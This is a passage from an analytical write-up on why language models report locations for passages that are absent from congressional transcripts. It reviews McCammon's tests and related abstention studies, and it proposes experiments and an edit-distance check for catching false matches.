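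For present passages, the paper gives the share of exact and off-by-one replies but has no category for absence signals. In the earlier run without reasoning, McCammon sorts all of Flash's replies into exact matches, off-by-one errors and shifts of two or more sentences. If Flash ever signaled absence by answering "0 to 0", that reply must be counted among the shifts, of which there were 7 in 180 trials in the best layout. The paper also does not make clear whether the requests for present passages offered an absence signal. McCammon writes that "all input prompts" contained the instruction, which may refer to the whole study or only to the absent-target test.

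### No repetition on newer models

The table covers six models, all from 2025, on one transcript. McCammon dropped the Claude models from the main run because of their cost, so it includes no Anthropic models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on models released in 2026, and current models could do better or worse.

Yılbırt, Litvak and Färber (2026), in *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection*, came closest to measuring this. They asked models, including GPT-5.4, to find when a given topic came up in a municipal meeting, using 420 topics from 200 transcripts. A search step first selected excerpts from the transcript. The model then either wrote a timestamp or, in the version that Yılbırt and colleagues recommend, chose the label of one excerpt. Every topic was somewhere in its transcript, and neither prompt gave the model a way to report a missing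 topic.

The search step often failed, however. In the recommended version, the five top-ranked excerpts included the correct time for only half of the topics, but GPT-5.4 chose an excerpt for all 420 topics. If it saw only those five, the correct time was missing from its options about 210 times. The instructions required the model to choose, so these replies don't give a false-positive rate. They show that a readable reply from a current system may contain no information about whether the passage was there.

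When models wrote the timestamp themselves, GPT-5.4 gave 14 replies that the scoring program could not read, compared with none for GPT-5.1 and two for GPT-5.2. Some of the 14 may have been attempts to report that the excerpts didn't cover the topic, but we can't tell because Yılbırt and colleagues count empty, invalid and unreadable replies together.

Repeating McCammon's test on a useful scale would be cheap. His costs per correct answer on present passages imply that one request to each of the six models costs about 25 cents in total. If requests for absent passages cost the same, the whole absent-target test cost about $23. Distinguishing a 2% false-positive rate from a 10% one would take about 135 independent passages of each length, which would cost about $170 at the same prices if each model tried each passage once. The passages would have to come from several days' debates, because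 the June 12 transcript has only about 44,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 sentences, enough for at most 100 separate ten-sentence passages.

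## Why longer passages may cause more false positives

An absent passage should be easier to reject when it is longer. Two members of the House may well say "I thank the gentleman for his work" on consecutive days, but they are very unlikely to follow it with the same nine sentences. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) applies this reasoning to whether a model has memorised a book. A five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", could be a coincidence, so researchers usually require a longer match before they call it memorisation.

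Short coincidental matches are also more likely in a long text. The paper criticises a study that counted matches of only five words. In 24 of that study's 243 results, each for one book and one model, these matches added up to a "coverage" of 20% to 51%, although no single output contained a matching run of more than 20 words. Similarly, a ten-sentence passage will almost never recur as a whole, but it is more likely than a single sentence to have something in common with the searched document.

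### The arithmetic of recurring sentences

Suppose that each sentence of a passage has a probability r of appearing somewhere in the searched document, independently of the others. For a passage of L sentences, the chance that all of them recur is rᴸ, and the chance that at least one recurs is 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ. With r = 2%, the two move in opposite directions:

| Passage length | Every sentence recurs | At least one sentence recurs |
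|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 312 million | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 98 quadrillion | 18.3% |

A model that accepts partial matches can produce a false positive this way only when some of the passage's sentences recur and others don't. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ − rᴸ. For a one-sentence passage it is zero, because if the sentence recurs, the whole passage is in the document. For ten sentences it is 18%, so a model that accepted half of these partial matches would have a false-positive rate of about 9%.

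This illustrates a mechanism. It was not fitted to McCammon's results, although the Gemini models' errors also appeared only on the longer passages. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has published a value of r for the two House transcripts.

The sentences aren't independent either, because stock phrases cluster. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 sentences, 20 of which also occur in the other day's transcript. If the 20 are scattered at random, about 18% of all ten-sentence passages contain at least one of them. If they form a single block in the middle, 29 of the 991 possible passages do, or 2.9%. But 11 of those 29 lie entirely inside the block, and each would appear in full in the other transcript if it has the same block in the same order. Clustering therefore makes partial matches rarer and complete copies much more common than the formulas give. A real House transcript is probably somewhere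 in between, since the opening procedure forms a block but "I yield back" occurs throughout the day.

### Rival explanations

A sentence that appears in both the passage and the document leads to a false positive only if the model treats it as enough evidence that the whole passage is present. If partial matches are the cause, the locations the model reports should contain the shared text, and passages that have nothing in common with the document should rarely produce false positives.

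Models also treat partial support as complete in other tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes. For most models, the quotes supported at least part of nearly every claim, but the share of claims fully supported ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, two models answered questions that their source covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%, so the models could avoid unsupported claims when the instruction was clear. This is relevant because McCammon's prompt was ambiguous about partial matches.

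People make a related mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that early or smaller language models often did the same. A familiar context can evidently hide a false detail, but this is only an analogy. The question has one wrong word, while nine of a null target's ten sentences may be missing from the document. This difference is also the best objection to the partial-match explanation, because a longer passage provides more evidence that it doesn't match.

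Mislabelled targets are a less likely cause. If the model has to find the whole passage, longer passages should be mislabelled less often because complete copies of them are rarer, so the false positives should be concentrated on single sentences. McCammon found the opposite. Mislabelling could still explain this under a looser matching rule that counts a passage as present if any part of it recurs, or if a block of procedure recurs with a new date and name. But the GPT-5 models should then have returned the location of the copy at least once, and they never did.

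A third possibility is that models treat a long request as evidence that the text is in the document. People who paste ten sentences and ask where they are have usually copied them from the document, and a model could learn this from its training data. In signal detection terms, the criterion would shift towards giving a location as the request gets longer. False positives would then increase, even for passages that share nothing with the document, and false negatives would fall. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro found every present passage of five and ten sentences but missed some single sentences. However, long passages are also more distinctive, which would produce the same result. No published experiment has tested this idea.

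Models may also fail to check every sentence. This can cause more errors on long passages only if the model stops early, for example when it finds one sentence that matches and assumes the other nine do too. Like the first explanation, this one requires the passage to share some text with the document. In the first, the model registers the mismatch but considers a partial match good enough, whereas here it never compares the rest. If the model instead skips sentences at random, longer passages should produce fewer errors. Suppose that it checks each sentence with a probability of 50% and answers "absent" if any sentence it checks is missing. When all the sentences are missing, it will wrongly report finding a single-sentence passage half the time and a ten-sentence passage about 0.1% of the time.

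McCammon's figures on reasoning give a weak reason to doubt that models skip most of a long passage. When the request came before the transcript, the median amount of reasoning grew by about 100 tokens for each extra sentence in a passage that was in the transcript. A transcript sentence takes about 44 tokens with its timestamps, so this was enough to write out each added sentence twice. However, the token counts don't show how the models used them, and the figures don't cover passages that weren't in the transcript.

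Finally, the rise with length could be due to chance, in which case it would disappear in a larger sample. The counts make pure chance somewhat implausible, but chance could still explain part of the rise. For example, partial matches might cause the errors and happen to be unusually common among the six ten-sentence passages. The true rate at length 10 could then be much lower than the measured one.

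### What studies of missing text suggest

*AbsenceBench*, which asks models to identify lines deleted from a text, could be taken as evidence that language models are generally bad at noticing what is missing, which would be a deeper explanation. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, each missing about a tenth of its lines, with an average input of 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 score of 71.2. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7, although it gets a perfect score on needle-in-a-haystack tests of the same length.

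The models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code instead of deleting lines, three models scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The same models' scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives weight to earlier positions in its input as it processes each word. A line that is present occupies positions that can receive weight, but a deleted line occupies none. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line. The table gives the average F1 scores:

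| Model | No marker | Ten underscores | The words "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

Even a row of underscores, with no statement that anything is missing, raised the scores by 11 to 14 points. The attention proposal predicts this increase, but the increase doesn't establish that the proposal is correct. The marker also shows the model exactly where to look, which would help with almost any difficulty in comparing two long texts.

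The proposal only partly applies to passage search, because a passage request specifies the text to look for, so a model can compare each sentence of the transcript with it. But if no sentence matches, no position in the transcript marks the absence, which may make it harder for the model to answer "absent" than to give a location.

But that difficulty should be the same at every length, because one missing sentence and ten missing sentences both leave nothing to attend to. Fu and colleagues found that models generally did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that a model can keep copying when several missing lines are next to each other. If anything, longer absences therefore seem easier to detect. The models' rankings also differ between the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on *AbsenceBench* but made five of the eleven false positives in McCammon's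 test.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether a language model acting as a judge can spot errors in a clinical note when it also reads the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one copy containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting a tie as half, so that guessing would score 50%. Across eight versions, the judge scored 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for missing ones.

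Changing the wording and repeating votes helped only slightly. The most effective change was to list the facts in the transcript and then ask, for each one, whether the note contained it. On 131 pairs with a missing fact, which Fox and colleagues had set aside for this comparison, a judge asked a single open question averaged 57.0%. The same judge scored 63.4% when the prompt included the list of facts, and the method that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 78.6%. Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. But when judging single notes without a correct copy for comparison, the best version of that method flagged only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, along with 2.7% of the correct ones.

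A request to find one sentence tells the model what text to look for, as did the questions that helped. A request to find ten sentences combines ten such questions but asks for a single answer, so the model has to separate them itself. If it judges the passage as a whole instead, it may lose some of the benefit.

Fox and colleagues also show how an overall score can hide a missing part. On average, their method found 95.3% of the listed facts in correct notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. Flagging notes that scored below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact, based on the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

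This comparison is limited because each clinical note lacked only one fact out of about 38, while a null target from another day's debate usually has few or no sentences in the document. A model should be able to reject such a target from an overall impression. The clinical results are most relevant to near matches, where nine of the target's ten sentences are in the document. They also support the idea that a model might stop checking after one match, but they don't show that it does.

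*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) also included the missing text in the prompt, asking seven models whether a court decision supported a given legal claim. The models accepted 15.4% of the claims that were absent from the decision, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. Models can therefore accept absent content even when the prompt states exactly what to look for. However, this task tested meaning rather than wording, and the result doesn't explain why a longer claim would be harder to reject.

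### Other measurements by length

McCammon's test appears to be the only published one that counts false positives by the number of sentences requested. The nearest comparison is *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), which used a separate language model to judge whether generated texts were grounded in their source. It reports the judge's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen grounded text above an ungrounded one, for texts of different lengths:

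| Length of text in characters | AUROC of the judge |
|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 0.894 ± 0.042 |
| 90 to 127 | 0.926 ± 0.029 |
| 128 to 173 | 0.968 ± 0.019 |
| 174 to 853 | 0.903 ± 0.040 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 0.803 ± 0.106 |

The judge did best on texts of medium length. It did worst on the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 texts, and the margin of error is so wide that the drop could be noise. The correlation between text length and the judge's errors was 0.173, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation in errors. AUROC also reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts, so the drop in AUROC doesn't show that false positives increased.

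Text-matching software has a similar peak, for a different reason. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) measured how often three methods could locate quotations in scientific papers, using 18,580 quotations. The best method did best on quotations of 81 to 160 characters and worse on longer ones, which run across line breaks and pick up stray symbols. These errors are missed matches, equivalent to false negatives, so length can make a passage harder to find as well as harder to reject.

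*Grounding with Confidence* (2026) tested a close analogue of the document swap in video search. Models had to find the moment in a video that fits a written description, and each matching description was paired with one taken from a different video. The prompt allowed an empty answer, but one model, TimeLens2-4B, still returned a moment for 66% to 91% of the mismatched descriptions, depending on the dataset. Nobody had checked all the mismatches by hand, so some of the returned moments may have been correct.

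*Learning to Refuse* (2025) shows examples of the same failure with descriptions that are related to the video but don't match it, such as a chef standing in front of a plain wall. Models trained to refuse such requests did so. These descriptions are short, so a high rate of false positives clearly doesn't require a long request. But a video model has to interpret what a scene shows and can't compare it with the request word for word.

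### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment is to examine the locations that the models returned. For each false positive, the tester compares the requested passage with the text at that location and with a few hundred random stretches of equal length from the same document. If the returned text is no more similar to the passage than the random stretches are, shared text can't be the reason for the false positive. A returned range of one sentence suggests that the model located a fragment, while a range of ten sentences suggests that it treated the whole stretch as a match.

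The other experiments change one thing at a time. Suppose again that the ten-sentence speech about farming shares only "I ask my colleagues to vote yes" with the bridge debate, and a model reports a false location for the speech. The tester deletes that sentence from the debate, closes the gap in the timestamps and repeats the request. Editing the debate is better than editing the speech because the request stays the same. If the errors persist after all shared sentences are removed, partial matches are not the main cause.

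To test the reverse, the tester starts with a speech that has nothing in common with the debate and inserts one of the speech's sentences, such as "Our farmers cannot survive another dry summer", into the debate at a known time. A second version has an unrelated sentence of the same length in the same place, in case any insertion affects the reply. The planted sentence should come from the beginning, middle or end of the speech in different trials. If models check the opening and assume the rest, the first sentence should cause the most errors. Current models may correctly say that the speech is absent in every trial. In that case the tester can plant three sentences, then six, then nine, to find how much overlap leads a model to claim that the whole speech is there.

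Longer passages usually contain more sentences. The tester can separate the effects of word count and sentence count by comparing passages of four long sentences with passages of ten short ones, all about 120 words long. If models treat a long request as a sign that the passage is present, the two groups should have similar false-positive rates. If shared sentences are the cause, the ten-sentence passages should have a higher rate, because they contain more sentences and short sentences recur more often. The tester also needs to record how many sentences each passage shares with the document.

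Shuffling the ten sentences of a null target keeps every word and every shared sentence but breaks up longer runs. Errors that depend on single shared sentences should persist, while those caused by a hidden copy of a whole block, such as the opening procedure, should become less common because the requested order no longer occurs in the document. Shuffling also makes a speech incoherent, which might itself make a model less likely to claim it found the passage. Replies to shuffled passages are therefore weaker evidence than replies to planted sentences.

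The table gives the expected change in false positives under each explanation except chance:

| Explanation | Delete shared sentences | Plant one sentence | Same words, more sentences | Shuffle | Returned location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partial match is treated as enough | Nearly all disappear | New errors at the planted sentence | Increase | Little change | Contains shared text |
| The target is mislabelled | Disappear | No new errors | Little change | Decrease | Contains a copy or near copy |
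| A long request suggests presence | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | No more similar than random text |
| The model stops checking early | Nearly all disappear | New errors, mostly for the sentence it checks first | Increase | Depends on which sentence comes first | Contains the sentence it checked |

Chance needs a different test, which is simply a larger sample of new passages at each length.

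The first and last rows are hard to distinguish using these results alone, so the tester should also vary the instructions. One version of the prompt can define a location as correct only if every sentence of the passage occurs there, in order. The fact-checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly allows a claim to be accepted only when the evidence establishes all of it, and has a separate label for evidence that covers only part. If the stricter instruction removes the errors, the models were probably treating a partial match as good enough. If the errors remain, a second version can require a verdict on each sentence before the final answer. Fewer errors with this version would suggest that the models had not been checking every sentence.

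These comparisons can be fairly small because each passage serves as its own control. Passages that give the same result in both conditions don't affect a sign test. If six passages change from a correct absence to a false positive when the tester plants a sentence, and none changes the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

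## Effects of document length, similar text and reasoning

McCammon's absent-target test produced eleven false positives, but it varied only the model and the passage length, so it doesn't show whether a longer document, more text on the same subject, a different prompt order or less reasoning would have produced more. Nobody appears to have published a test that varies any of these factors while models look for an absent passage.

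The available evidence comes from two other kinds of test. One measures how often models give false answers to questions whose answers are missing from the supplied text. These errors resemble false positives, except that the model has to judge meaning instead of comparing wording. The other measures whether models can find passages that are present, so it can't reveal false positives.

### Similar text

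The best evidence that related text causes false answers comes from the test built on a guide to criminal charges in Victoria. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* replaced the supporting passage and the rest of its topic with ten other passages, chosen in five ways. Random sampling mostly produced unrelated text. BM25, a standard search formula, picked passages that shared words with the question. Contriever, Nomic and GloVe, which represent texts as lists of numbers, picked the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's. A parallel test kept the supporting passage and added nine others chosen in the same five ways.

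Four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, answered 100 questions under each condition, so each percentage is based on 400 replies:

| How the other passages were chosen | Supporting passage removed: correct refusals | Supporting passage kept: fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GloVe | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Contriever | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| BM25 | 74.0% | 61.8% |
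| Nomic | 73.8% | 57.5% |

When the supporting passage was missing, the models failed to refuse 26% of the time with BM25's passages and 5% of the time with random ones. That gap is too large to be noise, even if only the 100 questions count as independent. When the supporting passage was present, the models attempted slightly fewer answers with BM25's passages (75.0%) than with random ones (78.5%). Together, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.3 with BM25's passages and 2.4 with random ones. Related text therefore made it harder for the models to tell whether the supporting passage was present, rather than just making them more likely to answer.

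The GloVe row shows that results on answerable questions predict false answers poorly. GloVe's passages reduced correct answers the most, but models that saw only those passages usually refused to answer. BM25's passages reduced correct answers less but caused far more false answers.

A different test found almost no false answers with related passages. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, three small models received five highly ranked passages that lacked the answer. When the prompt told them to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the time. The models tested on legal questions were mostly much larger, so size doesn't explain the difference, but the kind of question might. The small models had to extract a name, date or similar fact, and string matching had confirmed that the passages didn't contain it. A legal question can have a partial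 answer, and a related passage from another topic may contain a correct answer.

The small models did much worse when one of the five passages supported a wrong answer. For example, for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the altered passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered when the prompt allowed them to abstain. Natural Questions mostly asks for single facts, while HotpotQA requires combining several.

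| Model | Questions | Answer missing | Wrong answer planted | Wrong answer planted, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0 | 43.1 | 25.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.9 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

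The benchmark counts all these answers as failures, which seems harsh. The prompt's instruction was to use only the supplied context, and a model that replied "Anne Archer" followed it. Such a model usually had no way to detect the error, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages.

A model searching for a passage could compare a near copy with the request word for word, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often near copies would mislead it. Together, the two studies suggest that text that looks like what was requested matters more than text on the same subject, but a test on absent passages would have to confirm this.

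An older study, *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023), shows how common false answers used to be. It introduced NoMIRACL, a dataset of questions in 18 languages. A search system retrieved up to ten Wikipedia passages for each question, and native speakers judged whether any was relevant. For example, the question "What does the AC button on the calculator stand for?" brought up the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button. The model had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know".

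When every passage was irrelevant, GPT-4 replied 35.5% of the time that the answer was present. The rate was lowest for Mixtral, at 17.4%, and over 80% for the Llama 2 and Orca-2 models. But Mixtral missed more than 40% of the answers that were present.

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones. Newer models' results on other tasks vary too much to show a consistent improvement. The newer models in the legal study still gave false answers about a quarter of the time with closely related passages, while five recent models gave none in a test of document length.

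### Document length

McCammon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents of nine lengths, from 100,000 to 900,000 tokens. The documents were cut from three joined sittings of Congress, including Senator Cory Booker's 25-hour speech. Each length had 180 trials with exact wording and 180 with light rewording. Reasoning was off, and the request came first.

With exact wording, the model located more than 95% of passages in documents of up to 400,000 tokens, 87% at 500,000 and 84% at 900,000. With rewording, it located about 85% in the shorter documents and 69% at 900,000. If replies off by one sentence count as correct, accuracy with exact wording stays above 94% up to 800,000 tokens. So in most of the errors up to that length, the model had found the passage but misplaced its boundaries.

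These figures can't predict false positives, because a longer document affects present and absent passages differently. Added text can't match a present passage better than the exact copy already in the document, but each added hour of debate may contain a closer partial match for an absent passage than any before it.

Suppose each sentence in a passage has a 2% chance of also appearing in a 120,000-token document, and each further 120,000 tokens adds an independent 2% chance. At 480,000 tokens, the chance for each sentence is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%, and a ten-sentence passage has a 55% chance of sharing at least one sentence with the document, up from 18% at 120,000 tokens. The real increase would be smaller, because a stock phrase that appears at all will probably appear early in the document. But if partial matches cause false positives, searches for long passages in long documents should produce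 the most.

Two studies from 2026 varied document length while the requested information was missing, and they reached very different results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested open-weight models on documents that a program had generated from a database. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about details missing from a particular document, so any specific answer was invented. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random its replies are.

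With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models invented answers to 5% to 7%. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, reports that the rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens and exceeded 10% for every model at 200,000.

This increase is partly due to a change in which models were tested. Thirty-five models were tested at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and only 11 at 200,000, because the others did not support such long inputs. GLM 4.5, which invented fewer than 2% of its answers in the shortest documents, was not among the 11. Two of the 11, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B, already exceeded 10% at 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3.1 rose only from 6.4% to 7.7% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens at the lowest temperature, although those runs used different hardware.

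Similar text may also account for some of the increase. The longer collections contain more documents generated from the same templates, so more of them resemble a document that would answer a question about a missing person. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of similar text from the effect of length.

The other study, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), found no invented answers at any document length in 5,760 replies to questions about facts that the text never stated. Eliav generated a fictional reference work with 8,780 named solar systems, guilds and creatures, and cut it to lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models. Each received the text in four formats, such as prose or a table, and answered each question three times.

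The number of independent results is much smaller than 5,760. If every question appeared in all four formats, there were 480 combinations of question, length and model. If those were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.6%. The true limit is higher because the models answered the same questions.

Results from the longest documents are also weaker evidence than the others. Near the longest input a model could handle, it often refused to answer anything, with refusal rates rising from zero to between 79% and 90%, and a model that refuses everything can't invent an answer. The results up to about 64,000 tokens are more convincing because the models still answered nearly all the questions about facts that were in the documents.

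Newer models, easier questions or fewer similar passages could each explain the difference between the studies. The divide between open and commercial models doesn't fully explain it, since Eliav's two Qwen models also invented nothing. Neither study asked models for a location, so the safest conclusion is that longer documents can increase false answers for some models, while several recent ones avoid them in documents much longer than a House transcript.

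### Request before or after the document

In one experiment, McCammon put the request either before or after the transcript and arranged each transcript line in four ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched for 60 present passages three times in each combination, with reasoning off. The table gives the percentage located exactly:

| Layout of each line | Request before transcript | Request after transcript |
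|---|---|---|
| Sentence, then both times | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Start time, sentence, end time | 83.3 | 55.0 |
| Both times, then sentence | 72.2 | 38.9 |
| JSON | 83.3 | 52.2 |

Putting the request first was better in every layout. These models process text from beginning to end, so they can compare each sentence with the request while processing the transcript only if the request comes first.

The position of the request matters less for stronger models. With reasoning on and the transcript in JSON, moving the request to the end lowered average accuracy from 97% to 93% for GPT-5, from 91% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 23% to 7% for Flash-Lite.

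In the experiment without reasoning, moving the request to the end of the JSON prompt caused 56 more errors. In 31 of them, the model found the passage but returned a boundary that was off by exactly one sentence. A null target has no boundary, so this result doesn't show that an early request also prevents false positives. The effect of the order on absent passages could be smaller or even reversed.

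One result from NoMIRACL bears on this question, although it moved the instructions rather than the request. Thakur and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt for Mistral 7B, one of which repeated the instructions after the passages. The last column shows the d′ that these average rates imply:

| Prompt | False "answer is present" | Missed answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% | 0.91 |
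| Describes the model as an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% | 0.90 |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% | 1.12 |
| Asks for a step-by-step explanation | 30.3% | 33.8% | 0.93 |

Repeating the instructions helped Mistral 7B find answers that were present, but it also raised false answers by 16 percentage points. A tester who checked only questions whose answers were present would have called the new prompt a clear improvement. Mistral 7B is old and small, so the size of the effect may differ in newer, larger models, but the same trade-off could easily go unnoticed in passage search.

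Both orders are worth testing because the order can affect the price. Providers can store the processed form of a prompt's opening text and reuse it at a discount. A pipeline that looks for a hundred quotations in one transcript can therefore save money by putting the transcript first and the request at the end.

### Reasoning

Reasoning clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash locate passages that were present. McCammon compared five limits on the number of reasoning tokens, using the best and worst layouts from the previous experiment:

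| Reasoning limit | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 88.9% | 37.2% |
| Set by the model | 95.6% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.1% | 72.2% |
| 5,000 tokens | 96.1% | 76.7% |
| 20,000 tokens | 93.9% | 71.1% |

Raising the limit above 1,000 tokens made no clear difference, because the model used only about 600 to 850 on average whatever the limit. The experiment therefore compares some reasoning with none, and doesn't show what a much longer search would achieve.

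Models trained to reason often do worse when information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared such models with the ordinary instruction-following versions they were based on. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones, and they often invented the missing part of a problem. Some expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when not to answer improved both kinds of model.

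*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that seven reasoning models tended to abstain less well than their instruction-following versions. Their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although it often identified the missing information early. Part of their difficulty seems to be abstaining once they have identified what is missing.

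In the NoMIRACL test, Mistral 7B gave fewer false answers but missed more real ones when prompted to explain its reasoning. Its d′ barely changed, so the model had become more cautious without getting better at detecting missing answers.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports a similar drawback in small models. Telling them to reason about whether the context was sufficient lowered the share of misleading questions they answered from 41.6% to 37.8% on average, and most of that drop came from Phi-4-mini. But when the context was partly irrelevant, the same instruction raised needless abstentions from 8.7% to 11.5% of the questions the models had shown they could answer.

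These findings are compatible because one concerns training and the other concerns prompting. Training a model to reason changes its general behavior and may reward it for always producing an answer. A prompt that asks for an explanation directs the model's attention to the evidence without changing the model. The choice most users have is whether to turn reasoning on or off in a current model, which is different from both.

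Reasoning may also help more with passage search than with these tasks. A model can use its reasoning to copy out the closest text and compare it with the request word for word, but reasoning can't supply a fact that a problem leaves out. The Gemini models made their eleven false positives with reasoning on, so it doesn't prevent every error. We would need a run with reasoning off to tell whether it prevented others.

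### A factorial design

Testing one factor at a time would miss effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as long passages causing errors only in long documents. A *factorial* design tests every combination. McCammon's layout experiment used this design, with 1,440 trials, but every passage was present in the document. Touchent and de la Clergerie included absent facts and crossed five document lengths with three positions in their 1,500 pairs. Their test set was only 15% of those pairs, about 15 per combination, which is too few to measure a rare error.

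In this design, each document has one fixed slot, which the tester fills with the requested passage, an altered copy of it, or an unrelated passage of about the same length. The altered copy changes one detail in every sentence, such as "forty" to "fifty", so no complete sentence of the requested passage is in the document. The rest of the document is the same in all three versions.

| Factor | Settings |
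|---|---|
| Passage length | 1 sentence; 10 sentences |
| Text in the slot | The passage; an altered copy; an unrelated passage |
| Document length | 100,000 tokens; 400,000 tokens |
| Request | Before the document; after it |
| Reasoning | Off; on |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Distinguishing a 2% false-positive rate from a 10% one requires 135 passages of each length, which makes 6,480 requests for each model. The passage is absent in 4,320 of them and present in 2,160. For each length, the slot should be near the beginning of the document for 45 passages, in the middle for 45 and near the end for 45.

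The longer document should consist of the shorter one plus more debate, and the tester has to search the added text for copies of every passage. It also helps to record each passage's closest match outside the slot. If false positives rise with document length only for passages that gained a closer match, similar text is a better explanation than length.

The 6,480 replies come from only 270 passages, so the tester should compute the confidence intervals by resampling whole passages. Detecting some combined effects also requires more passages. For example, suppose the false-positive rate is 10% for ten-sentence passages in long documents and 2% for the other three combinations of passage and document length. Detecting that pattern at one setting of the other factors takes about 183 passages of each length, if a model's replies in the short and long documents are unrelated.

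McCammon paid about $70 for 810 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging 500,000 tokens each. At the same price per token, the full design would cost about $280 for that model, plus a few dollars for the reasoning. Testing all five of McCammon's passage lengths instead of two would take 16,200 requests and cost about $700.

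## Checking a reported match with text search

A program can catch many false positives without knowing what caused them, because the request contains the text that should be at the reported location. The program looks up the sentences between the two times the model reported, normalises them and the target passage in the same way, and measures how similar the two texts are. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program treats the reply as "absent". It can reject a reply before comparing the texts if the times don't match the start and end of any sentence in the transcript.

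A common measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Suppose the printed record of the bridge debate contains the sentence "My district has waited nine long years for this money", and the model returns the location 19,900 to 23,400. The transcript has the same sentence without "long". Removing that word and a space takes five edits, and the longer sentence has 53 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/53, or about 91%. A program with a threshold of 80% accepts the location.

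Suppose the request is "Our farmers cannot survive another dry summer" and the model returns 23,800 to 27,000, where the transcript has "I ask my colleagues to vote yes". Turning one sentence into the other takes 33 edits, and the longer one has 45 characters, so the similarity is 27% and the program rejects the location. The score is above zero because even unrelated sentences have some letters and spaces in the same order.

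McCammon didn't publish the locations of the Gemini models' eleven false positives, so we can't tell how many this check would have caught. It would almost certainly have caught any that pointed to unrelated text or to text sharing only one sentence out of ten, but it could have missed a near copy.

### Why one threshold does not suit every length

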